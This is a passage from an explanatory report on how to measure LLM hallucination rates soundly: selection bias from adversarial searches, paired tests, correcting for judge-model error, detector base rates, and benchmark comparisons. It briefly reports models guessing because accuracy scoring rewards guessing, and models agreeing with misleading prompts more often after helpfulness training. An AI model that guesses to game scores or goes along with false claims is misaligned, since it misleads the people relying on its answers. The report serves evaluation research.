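Lee and colleagues say that their scores measure vulnerability under pressure and do not estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires a representative sample of what users ask. A search does not produce one, because it throws away the prompts that the model handles well.

A search for wordings that fail can find failures on far more questions than a user would. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the ways of asking each question. A search that tries 300 random wordings per question would find at least one failure on about 95% of the questions, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. A user who asks each question once would see a failure 1% of the time. A guided search would need fewer attempts.

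The 95% still matters if someone is trying to make the model fail, or if millions of people ask similar questions and one failure is serious. For anyone else, it means little without the number of attempts. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts and the failure rate of the unchanged prompt after the same number of attempts, as Liang and colleagues did.

### Question sets built from failures

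Selection also affects fixed question sets, where it is easier to overlook. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 80 that both get wrong. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first model's error rate on the new set is 100% and the second's is 40%. The second model looks far better only because the tester used the first to choose the questions.

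TruthfulQA, published in 2021 by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, is an early example. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3, and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on GPT-3. Reporting the two groups separately is good practice, because the second shows whether a result depends on the filtering. The second group still isn't a neutral sample, because the researchers already knew what sort of question GPT-3 got wrong.

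SimpleQA's filter was milder, requiring at least one wrong answer in four, but such a filter can still raise an error rate greatly. If a model answers 900 easy questions correctly 99% of the time and 100 hard ones correctly half the time, its error rate on all 1,000 is 5.9%. An easy question has a 3.9% chance of at least one wrong answer in four (1 − 0.99⁴), and a hard one has a 94% chance. The filter would therefore keep about 35 easy questions and 94 hard ones, and the model's error rate on new answers to those would be 37%.

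The four answers used for filtering would give an even higher error rate, about 46% among the questions that passed. If the tester then ran the same model again, its error rate would appear to fall from 46% to 37%, because some questions passed the filter only because the model happened to answer them wrongly. A developer could easily mistake this drop for progress. The tester can avoid the problem by discarding the answers used for filtering and collecting new ones.

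Hu and colleagues invite the public to submit new TrapQA questions that at least one leading model gets wrong. This is a sensible way to keep a test difficult as models improve, since a question that every model gets right can't distinguish between them. But the error rate on the submitted questions will depend on which models the contributors tried and how many questions they discarded. If contributors record both, later users can at least tell which models the set puts at a disadvantage.

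SECA and Hallucination-R1 start only with questions that models answered correctly. This makes sense when looking for rewordings that cause errors, but a first correct answer may have been lucky. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the question has a 60% chance of entering the test, and the model then has a 40% chance of failing on the next attempt even if the wording stays the same. Asking the original question several times before including it would remove many of these cases.

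## Scoring the tests and ruling out other explanations

If a model is marked right on a question and wrong on a reworded version, the rewording may have caused the error. But the model may also have been guessing both times, or the judge model may have misgraded one of the answers. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to compare answers question by question and find out how often the judge is wrong.

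### Counting what changed

1. Ask the model the original question and record the answer as right, wrong or an abstention.
2. In a new conversation with the same settings, ask the changed question and record the answer in the same way.
3. Ask the original question again, also in a new conversation, to see how often answers change by chance.
4. For each of the two second answers, count how many questions moved from one category to another.

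If the tester tries five rewordings and keeps the worst result, the original question needs five attempts too. The table shows invented results for 100 questions.

| First answer → second answer | Original question again | Reworded question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right → right | 64 | 56 |
| Right → wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Right → abstained | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong → wrong | 14 | 13 |
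| Wrong → abstained | 1 | 1 |
| Abstained → right | 0 | 0 |
| Abstained → wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Abstained → abstained | 9 | 7 |

The model hallucinated on 20% of all questions at first, 20% on the repeat and 28% after the rewording. Twelve answers went from right to wrong after the rewording, but five did so on the repeat, when nothing had changed, so the rewording probably accounts for about seven. Three of the new wrong answers replaced abstentions, which means the model became more likely to guess on those questions. A tester who recorded only "right" and "not right" would have missed this change.

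Overall accuracy can hide most changes between right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, the newest from 2025. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions changed category. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right with the original wording and 6.8% when the researchers took its most common result across wordings, yet 21.8% of questions changed category. Changes to or from a right answer can account for at most 15.9 of those percentage points, so at least 5.9 must come from moves between wrong answers and abstentions, which affect the hallucination rate but not accuracy.

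The direction of answer changes matters as much as their number. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording a question about mammograms turned 88 of MedGemma-4B's right answers wrong and 75 of its wrong answers right, so its accuracy barely changed. Qwen2-VL-7B changed fewer answers, but 60 went from right to wrong and only 1 from wrong to right.

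McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the pairs that changed. In the invented results, 15 answers became hallucinations after the rewording and 7 stopped being hallucinations. If the rewording had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The rise from 20% to 28% is therefore weak evidence of an effect. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. A more uneven split needs fewer pairs to provide the same strength of evidence. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, of which 8 improved and 1 got worse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

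A statistically significant result shows that the changed questions were harder for the model, but the cause may be a bad rewording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points when they replaced words with synonyms, compared with 1.6 when they changed only the sentence structure. Nearly all the drops from synonyms were significant. But in their example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which someone who knew the theory well might hesitate to choose.

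### How much small samples leave open

A model can score perfectly on 100 questions and still fail on others. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so testers usually treat 3% as the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score. After 1,000 questions without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. Both limits apply only to questions like the ones in the test.

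Comparisons are even less certain. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another. The 95% confidence interval for this 15-point difference runs from a 7-point decline to a 37-point improvement.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this uncertainty. For a model's score A on a question x:

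total variance = variance across questions of the model's average score + average variance between repeated answers to the same question

The first term comes from the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier, and the second comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both.

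Wang found that the second term was larger for most pairs of models, so repeats are often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester ignores the pairing. Pairing the answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. A comparison between two wordings should benefit in the same way.

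### Correcting for the judge

The judge model's mistakes don't average out with more questions. Suppose a judge flags 8% of a model's answers as hallucinations. From a sample that people have also graded, the tester knows that the judge detects 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of true answers. If o is the observed rate, h the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

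o = d × h + f × (1 − h), so h = (o − f) / (d − f)

Here h = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. The actual rate is less than half the observed 8%, and about 60% of the flagged answers are true.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and add a confidence interval. Rewritten for hallucinations, and leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

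[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

In this formula, n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true and hallucinated answers that people also graded. With 1,000 answers in the test and 100 of each kind graded by people, the 3.5% estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 9%. Having people grade 1,000 true answers instead of 100 halves the margin. Grading more hallucinated answers hardly helps, because when hallucinations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge raises false alarms.

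The correction can mislead if the judge makes more errors on one set of answers than on the other. Suppose a model hallucinates on 10% of both the original and the reworded questions, and the judge detects 90% of hallucinations in each set. But it wrongly flags 5% of true answers to the original questions and 10% of true answers to the reworded ones, perhaps because of the odd wording. The judge then flags 13.5% of the original answers and 18% of the reworded ones. If the tester corrects both figures with the error rates from the original questions, the results are 10% and 15.3%, which widens the false increase from 4.5 points to 5.3.

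Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. One judge's d − f, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Using the same correction for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Testers should therefore have people grade separate samples of answers to the original and changed questions.

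### When hallucinations are rare

The same two error rates determine how much to trust a flag on a single answer. InterrogateLLM's best-known result was a balanced accuracy of 81% on film casts, where 87% of the answers counted as hallucinations. Suppose it flags 81% of hallucinations (its sensitivity) and passes 81% of true answers (its specificity). The table shows what would happen with 10,000 answers if 87% of them were hallucinations, and if only 5% were.

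| | 87% hallucinated | 5% hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations flagged | 7,047 | 405 |
| True answers flagged | 247 | 1,805 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 18% |
| Hallucinations passed | 1,653 | 95 |
| True answers passed | 1,053 | 7,695 |
| Share of passed answers that are false | 61% | 1.2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When only 5% of answers are hallucinations, there are so many true answers that the 19% it wrongly flags far outnumber the hallucinations. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 4% of true answers.

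Even so, the test can be useful when hallucinations are rare. Only 1.2% of passed answers are false, compared with 5% of all answers. Someone who checks every flagged answer by hand would examine 22% of the answers and find 81% of the hallucinations. In the first column, almost all flagged answers are false, but a pass is little reason to trust an answer because most passed answers are false too.

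A second detector could confirm the flags. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, an answer that both flagged would have a 49% chance of being a hallucination, up from 18%. If it always made the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 18%. In practice, two detectors often share some mistakes, particularly when both look for inconsistent answers.

### Errors that never change

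In the invented results above, the model answered 13 questions incorrectly both before and after the rewording. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, a test that checks only for disagreement would miss all 13 errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected each model's most likely answer to every question, plus 15 more sampled with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

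The next table gives the range of AUC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
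| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, because the researchers chose errors that didn't vary. A score below 0.5 means that the false answers looked more trustworthy than the true ones, some of which did vary. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare repeated answers, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors.

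Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words, so rewording the question or asking it backward might have exposed some of these errors, as MetaQA did with the repeated claim about the brain. The errors that every kind of test misses must be fewer than those in this experiment, but nobody seems to have measured how many fewer.

### Asking a second model

The last row of the table suggests that a second model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

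In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found much more agreement on questions with no true answer. They had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and mark one of the four options as correct. One question asked which particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". Models answering these questions chose the marked option 54% of the time, excluding refusals, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the model writing the question first made up a paragraph about the concept, agreement rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

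Clues in the options are part of the explanation. In the second kind of question, the marked option was often the longest. But when the researchers tried to guess the answers, they got only 35% right on the first kind and 55% on the second, so the models must also have been using something else they had in common.

These findings are compatible. Tan and colleagues used real questions, and the second model had often learned the answer, or at least something different. Zhou and colleagues used questions whose answers no model could have learned, and models with similar training tended to guess alike. Agreement between models is therefore least informative on obscure or invented topics, where a tester most needs a second opinion. Asking whether the concept is real works better, since the models in this study recognised invented concepts more readily when asked a yes-or-no question about them.

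### Learning from their own mistakes

Self-consistent errors may come from false statements in the training text, but later training can also create them. Many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if its final answer is right. The reward also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. For example, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract this, and correctly answer that Everest is the world's highest mountain.

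Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain such statements. They trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is, and measured how often the model chose its own false statement before and after the reward. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, but by only 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

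Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. The effect was strongest for the hardest training questions and persisted through a second round of training. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above" as the correct answer, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. This matters to testers because a model that once guessed wrong occasionally and sometimes abstained could start giving the same wrong answer consistently.

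The increase is modest, and choosing a statement from a list isn't the same as producing it unprompted. By a probability-based measure, the models also became more likely to generate the false statements in ordinary text, but Atmakuru and Goyal did not test whether the errors persisted under rewording or backward questions. Their training method resembles the ones many developers use, though the largest of the six models had only 30 billion parameters.

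### Testing the detectors

A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that are supposed to judge a model's reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. They changed the reasoning texts in two ways. FORCE replaced the final answer with the correct one, and REMOVE deleted the statement of the final answer. Neither changed the earlier reasoning, so a detector that actually judged the reasoning should have scored about the same under both.

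On a task that involves tracking objects as they change places, a detector called RACE had an AUC of 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE for reasoning by Gemma 3 27B. On graduate-level science questions, its AUC was 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE. An AUC of 0.24 means that RACE usually rated the faulty reasoning as more reliable than the sound reasoning.

FORCE makes every final answer the same, so it is unsurprising when detectors that only compare final answers fail. This is a fault only if someone presents the detector as a check on reasoning. Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector, TRACT, was much steadier, partly because it ignores the final answer by design. It measures signs of uncertain writing, such as more hedging as the reasoning goes on, and doesn't check whether any step is valid. Zollicoffer and colleagues accept that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient.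 Trace Inversion, which reconstructs the question from a model's reasoning, would be a good candidate for the same tests.

The labels used to evaluate a detector can be wrong too. Many researchers have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, to decide which answers are hallucinations. A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Jon Fosse" and a model replies, "The Norwegian author and playwright Jon Fosse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023." The reply is correct, but only two of its 15 words match, so it scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 15), or about 0.24, and counts as a hallucination.

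*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE labels with labels from a judge model, which agreed much better with human judgments. One detector flags an answer if the model gave its words a low probability. For Mistral 7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google, this detector's AUC was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. Semantic entropy was affected less. Its average AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge's labels are also flawed because they count refusals as hallucinations.

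Because ROUGE penalises long answers, a detector can look accurate by picking out the long ones. Length is also a real clue, since answers that the judge labelled false tended to be longer too. With the judge's labels, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Anyone proposing a new detector should report how well answer length detects false answers on the same questions, since length takes almost no work to measure.

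## Whether low published rates survive these tests

Some published hallucination rates are very low. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in 2025, had a rate of about 1% on LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long factual answers. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the revised version of Artificial Analysis's test of specialist knowledge. Giving a model the same items in a changed form is the best way to test whether such rates hold up. Comparing rates across benchmarks shows larger differences, but they are much harder to interpret.

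### What the 1% and the 4% count

LongFact's rate is the share of claims that are false. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a rate of about 1% without web search, and that such benchmarks usually cover topics with plenty of material online. At a 1% rate, an answer with 50 claims would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim, if the errors were independent.

According to Artificial Analysis, models answer each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 once, without tools. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the other 52%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 2% of all questions, or roughly 60.

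Published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google introduced a month after Argon, conflict. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's own page both give a rate of 11%. A news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), cites the same benchmark for its 4.2%. The 11% figure is the one to use because it comes from the company that ran the test. Voss may have cited Argon's rate by mistake. The lower figure may also be a share of all questions rather than of the 42% Carbon didn't answer correctly, since Carbon's wrong answers make up about 4.6% of all questions (11% of 42%).

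Argon's hallucination rate depends heavily on the question set. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% on the previous version of the benchmark, and the rate fell by almost three quarters on v1.1. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or wrong ones. Argon's accuracy hardly changed (50% before, 48% after), and GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate went from 51% to 50%. It is unclear why Argon's hallucination rate fell so much.

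Faulty questions may be part of the reason. A model that rarely guesses makes few real errors, so questions with a wrong answer key can account for a large share of its apparent errors. Argon answered about 7.5% of all questions incorrectly on the old version. If 3% of the questions had faulty keys, as estimated for SimpleQA, they could have produced up to 40% of those errors. But fixing those questions should also have lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate by several points, unless harder new questions raised it again.

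### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Most of the popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than answering "I don't know". Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

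Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The instructions set a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so the average result of answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 3 points at 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to use such scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh many accuracy tests that reward guessing.

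AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a 50% threshold. The table shows four models' results on v1.1. The wrong-answer figures, the scores with a penalty of 3, and some other figures (marked ≈) are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
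| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | ≈69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although Fable's accuracy is 20 points higher. Fable ranks first and Argon last by accuracy alone, but Fable ranks last with a penalty of 3. The last column is only illustrative, because the models weren't told about this penalty before they answered, and Fable might have abstained more if it had been.

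Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues want. In its main intelligence index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model gets half of N questions right and almost none wrong. One more right answer adds about 10/N points to the index. One more wrong answer raises the hallucination rate by about 2/N, which lowers the index by 5 × 2/N, or 10/N points. Guessing therefore improves the expected score only if the model is more than about 50% sure. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions scored on accuracy alone, where any guess is still worth making.

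### What abstention hides

A model can get a low hallucination rate without answering more questions correctly, as Argon did. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, it answered 50% of questions correctly, five percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 less than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's low rate to its declining much more often to answer when it doesn't have the answer. Its net score was 42, against 43 for GPT-6 Astra, so declining to answer roughly made up for having fewer correct answers.

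Some of the missing five points may come from questions that Argon could have answered correctly but did not answer. A tester could check by asking those unanswered questions again and instructing the model to give its best guess. If many of the guesses were right, the model would have abstained too often, but if nearly all were wrong, its abstentions would have been justified.

For a user, an abstention is usually much better than a false answer, so this is a real improvement. However, a rate that depends on abstention is only as stable as the model's tendency to abstain. On v1.1, Argon gave right answers to 48% of questions and wrong answers to 2%, and either abstained or was partly right on the other 50%. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insistent user gets it to answer a fifth of that last group, and half of the new answers are wrong. Wrong answers rise from 2% to 7% of all questions,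 and right answers from 48% to 53%. With no change in the model's knowledge, the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, rises from 4% (2 out of 52) to 15% (7 out of 47).

None of the experiments described in this section or earlier ones tried this on Argon or Carbon. Their low rates could plausibly fail to hold up under it, since other models that stopped abstaining under pressure adopted right and wrong suggestions about equally often.

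### HalluHard

GPT-5 had much higher hallucination rates on HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues that requires citations, than on LongFact. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One asks whether a witness's testimony is admissible in an assault trial. Another asks how survival analysis, a statistical method for studying the time until an event, deals with incomplete observations. A language model playing the user writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

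The full set was too expensive to run on every model. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three non-programming areas and checked five randomly chosen claims per reply, up to 1,500 per area. They used all 200 programming questions but graded each reply as a whole. A reply failed if its code tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function in a real library.

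| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
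| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |

The average combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per reply, so it is hard to interpret, and the separate columns are more useful. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate by more than half on research and medical questions but did not help with programming. Search also did not improve GPT-5.2's results on legal questions. These were leading models in late 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

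On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every level. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning doesn't always reduce errors because models also write longer and more detailed replies, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes.

To check HalluHard's judge model, two postgraduates spent about ten hours grading just over 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge matched their joint verdict on 87.9% of claims and SAFE, the grader that came with LongFact, on 81.8%, a difference of only about seven claims. There is still good reason to expect HalluHard's judge to do better, because it can read whole documents and SAFE uses only search-result snippets.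 The only evidence for or against a claim may be in a footnote or table deep inside a paper.

A judge that disagrees with people on 12% of claims can still distinguish a hallucination rate of 30% from one of 70%, but it would be far too inaccurate to confirm a rate of 1%. Claims on LongFact are easier to check, so graders should make fewer mistakes there, but those mistakes would have to be very rare to confirm a rate that low. If a grader missed half of the false claims, a true rate of 2% would look like 1%.

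### Why HalluHard does not refute LongFact

It would be easy to conclude from these results that GPT-5's rate of 1% on LongFact was wrong and that the true figure is closer to 70%. But four things changed between the tests:

- HalluHard deliberately includes obscure material. Half of its research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, whereas LongFact's topics are well covered online.
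- HalluHard requires a source for each claim. A model without web search has to cite from memory.
- HalluHard continues for three turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later, and rates rose over the conversation in the areas that required citations. In programming they fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.
- HalluHard's judge checks whether the cited source supports the claim, not only whether the claim is true.

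The last difference probably matters most. Suppose a model correctly explains that survival analysis can use incomplete observations but cites a paper that doesn't discuss them. HalluHard counts this as a hallucination, while a grader that checks only the facts would accept it. On research questions, Opus 4.5 without search cited a nonexistent or wrong source for 39% of its claims, and 84% of its claims lacked support in the cited source. With search, these figures fell to 7% and 30%. Some unsupported claims will have been false, but the published results don't show how many.

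HalluHard therefore shows that GPT-5's 1% rate does not carry over to long, sourced answers on obscure topics. This matters to lawyers and researchers, who need the sources to be right too. HalluHard does not show whether changing the form of a LongFact question would raise the rate. An experiment could test this by running LongFact's questions with HalluHard's citation rule, then adding its follow-up questions, and then its judge.

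Access to search can have just as large an effect in the opposite direction. GPT-5 with thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with web search and 55% without it. The questions were the same, so the improvement comes from the model being able to look things up.

### The same items under fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images. Their set has 2,170 items, of which 900 require a yes or no and 1,270 an open answer. They tested each model on the original items and then on altered versions.

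Some alterations made the text harder to follow by adding irrelevant material, extra constraints or complicated grammar. Some added a false claim from a supposed authority. Others changed the images by putting distracting objects in the background, adding blurred copies or supplying several images when only one was relevant. In the basic version, a search used a fifth of the items to find which alterations caused the most hallucinations.

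| Model | Hallucination rate, original items | Hallucination rate, altered items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 36.5% |

Both rates rose by six or seven points, or a little over a fifth of their original value. If the figures for GPT-5.2 cover all 2,170 items, the increase is about 130 answers, which is too many to be due to chance. (The main results give 27.7% for GPT-5.2 on the original items, so its starting point is uncertain by about half a point.)

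This is a better comparison than the one between LongFact and HalluHard because each altered item has an original. It still tests more than wording, because the average prompt became about 17 times longer and a false claim from an authority is a form of pressure rather than a rewording. Since the search favoured alterations that caused failures, the six points probably overstate the effect of a typical change. But the basic search chose kinds of alteration that worked in general rather than the most damaging version of each item, so the six points are not a worst case either.

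Grading is a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues compared the measure behind these rates with human judgments. It flagged 90.5% of the answers that people considered hallucinations, but also about a third of those they accepted (calculated from the published scores). With the same error rates, it would flag at least 33% of GPT-5.2's answers even if the model never hallucinated. The measured rate was only 28.2%, so the error rates on GPT-5.2 must have been different, and there is no sound way to use the human comparison to correct the result.

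Part of the six-point rise could also come from longer answers, which may have led to more false positives from the grader. Zhou and colleagues found that this measure tends to penalise wordy replies and that longer prompts often produce longer answers.

The experiment also can't show whether a model hallucinates more because it has lost knowledge or because it abstains less often when unsure. Its accuracy figure is 100% minus the hallucination rate. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 63.5% as its hallucination rate rose from 29.8% to 36.5%. A reply counts as accurate if the grader doesn't match it to a wrong answer, so an abstention probably counts as accurate too.

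### Factual errors and misleading prompts

The same study suggests that a low rate on ordinary questions doesn't reliably predict good behaviour on adversarial ones, so testers shouldn't use it as a reason to skip most adversarial tests. Zhou and colleagues divided the original items into categories, including factual questions and prompts that invite the model to agree with something misleading. The table shows results for three sizes of InternVL3.5, an open model, after the first and last stages of training.

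| Model size | Factual hallucinations, first → last stage | Hallucinations on misleading prompts, first → last stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | 18.5% → 9.5% | 24.5% → 39% |
| 30 billion parameters | 27% → 18% | 12.5% → 22% |
| 38 billion parameters | 12.5% → 12% | 26.5% → 33.5% |

In all three, the model went along with misleading prompts more often. In two of them, it also made far fewer factual errors. A developer who tested the model only on factual questions would have seen improvement or no change.

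Zhou and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards helpfulness, and call the result an "alignment tax". Their figures only partly support this. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate on misleading prompts rose by six points when the developers first trained it to follow instructions, and by another eight in the final reinforcement learning stage. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the rate rose before the final stage, then fell slightly during it.

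OpenAI's models don't follow a simple pattern either. GPT-5 hallucinated on 2.5% of the factual items and 29% of the misleading ones. GPT-5.1 had lower rates on both, at 0.5% and 17%, but its rate on items it should have declined to answer was 82%, up from 68.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had higher rates than GPT-5.1 in all three categories. Each category seems to contain about 200 items, so 0.5% is a single error and small differences mean little.

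A false premise doesn't always make a question harder. In a separate experiment with short answers, Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item appears in the training text enough to prompt a guess but not enough to supply the answer, while an invented item doesn't appear at all.

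This is compatible with BullshitBench, where many models accepted invented concepts, because a model can easily tell that it doesn't recognise an invented title, whereas "narrative viscosity" combines familiar words that it can interpret. The rate on false premises therefore depends on the kind of falsehood tested, and one score cannot represent all of them.

### Comparing the evidence

For text-only questions, the clearest evidence is the study of presuppositions by Sathyanathan and colleagues, listed first in the table below. Artificial Analysis (2026) added a consistency test, AA-Symmetry, to the second version of its index for decision models, which choose between given options and report their confidence. The test alters 120 questions by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating a yes-or-no question, then measures how consistent the model's probabilities stay.

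The same index now uses ten wordings for its "I don't know" option. This is a sensible precaution for any test that rewards abstention, because a model might have learned to choose one familiar phrase regardless of whether it can answer the question.

The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the change itself caused the difference. Strong evidence requires testing the same items before and after the change, with a suitable control. Results marked as worst cases come from searches for failures.

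| Test | Size of the change | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm wording of a false claim (Sathyanathan and colleagues) | False claims not rejected: Gemini 2.5 Pro 16% → 24%, GPT-5 Mini 21% → 33% | Strong: same claims, with a neutral question as control |
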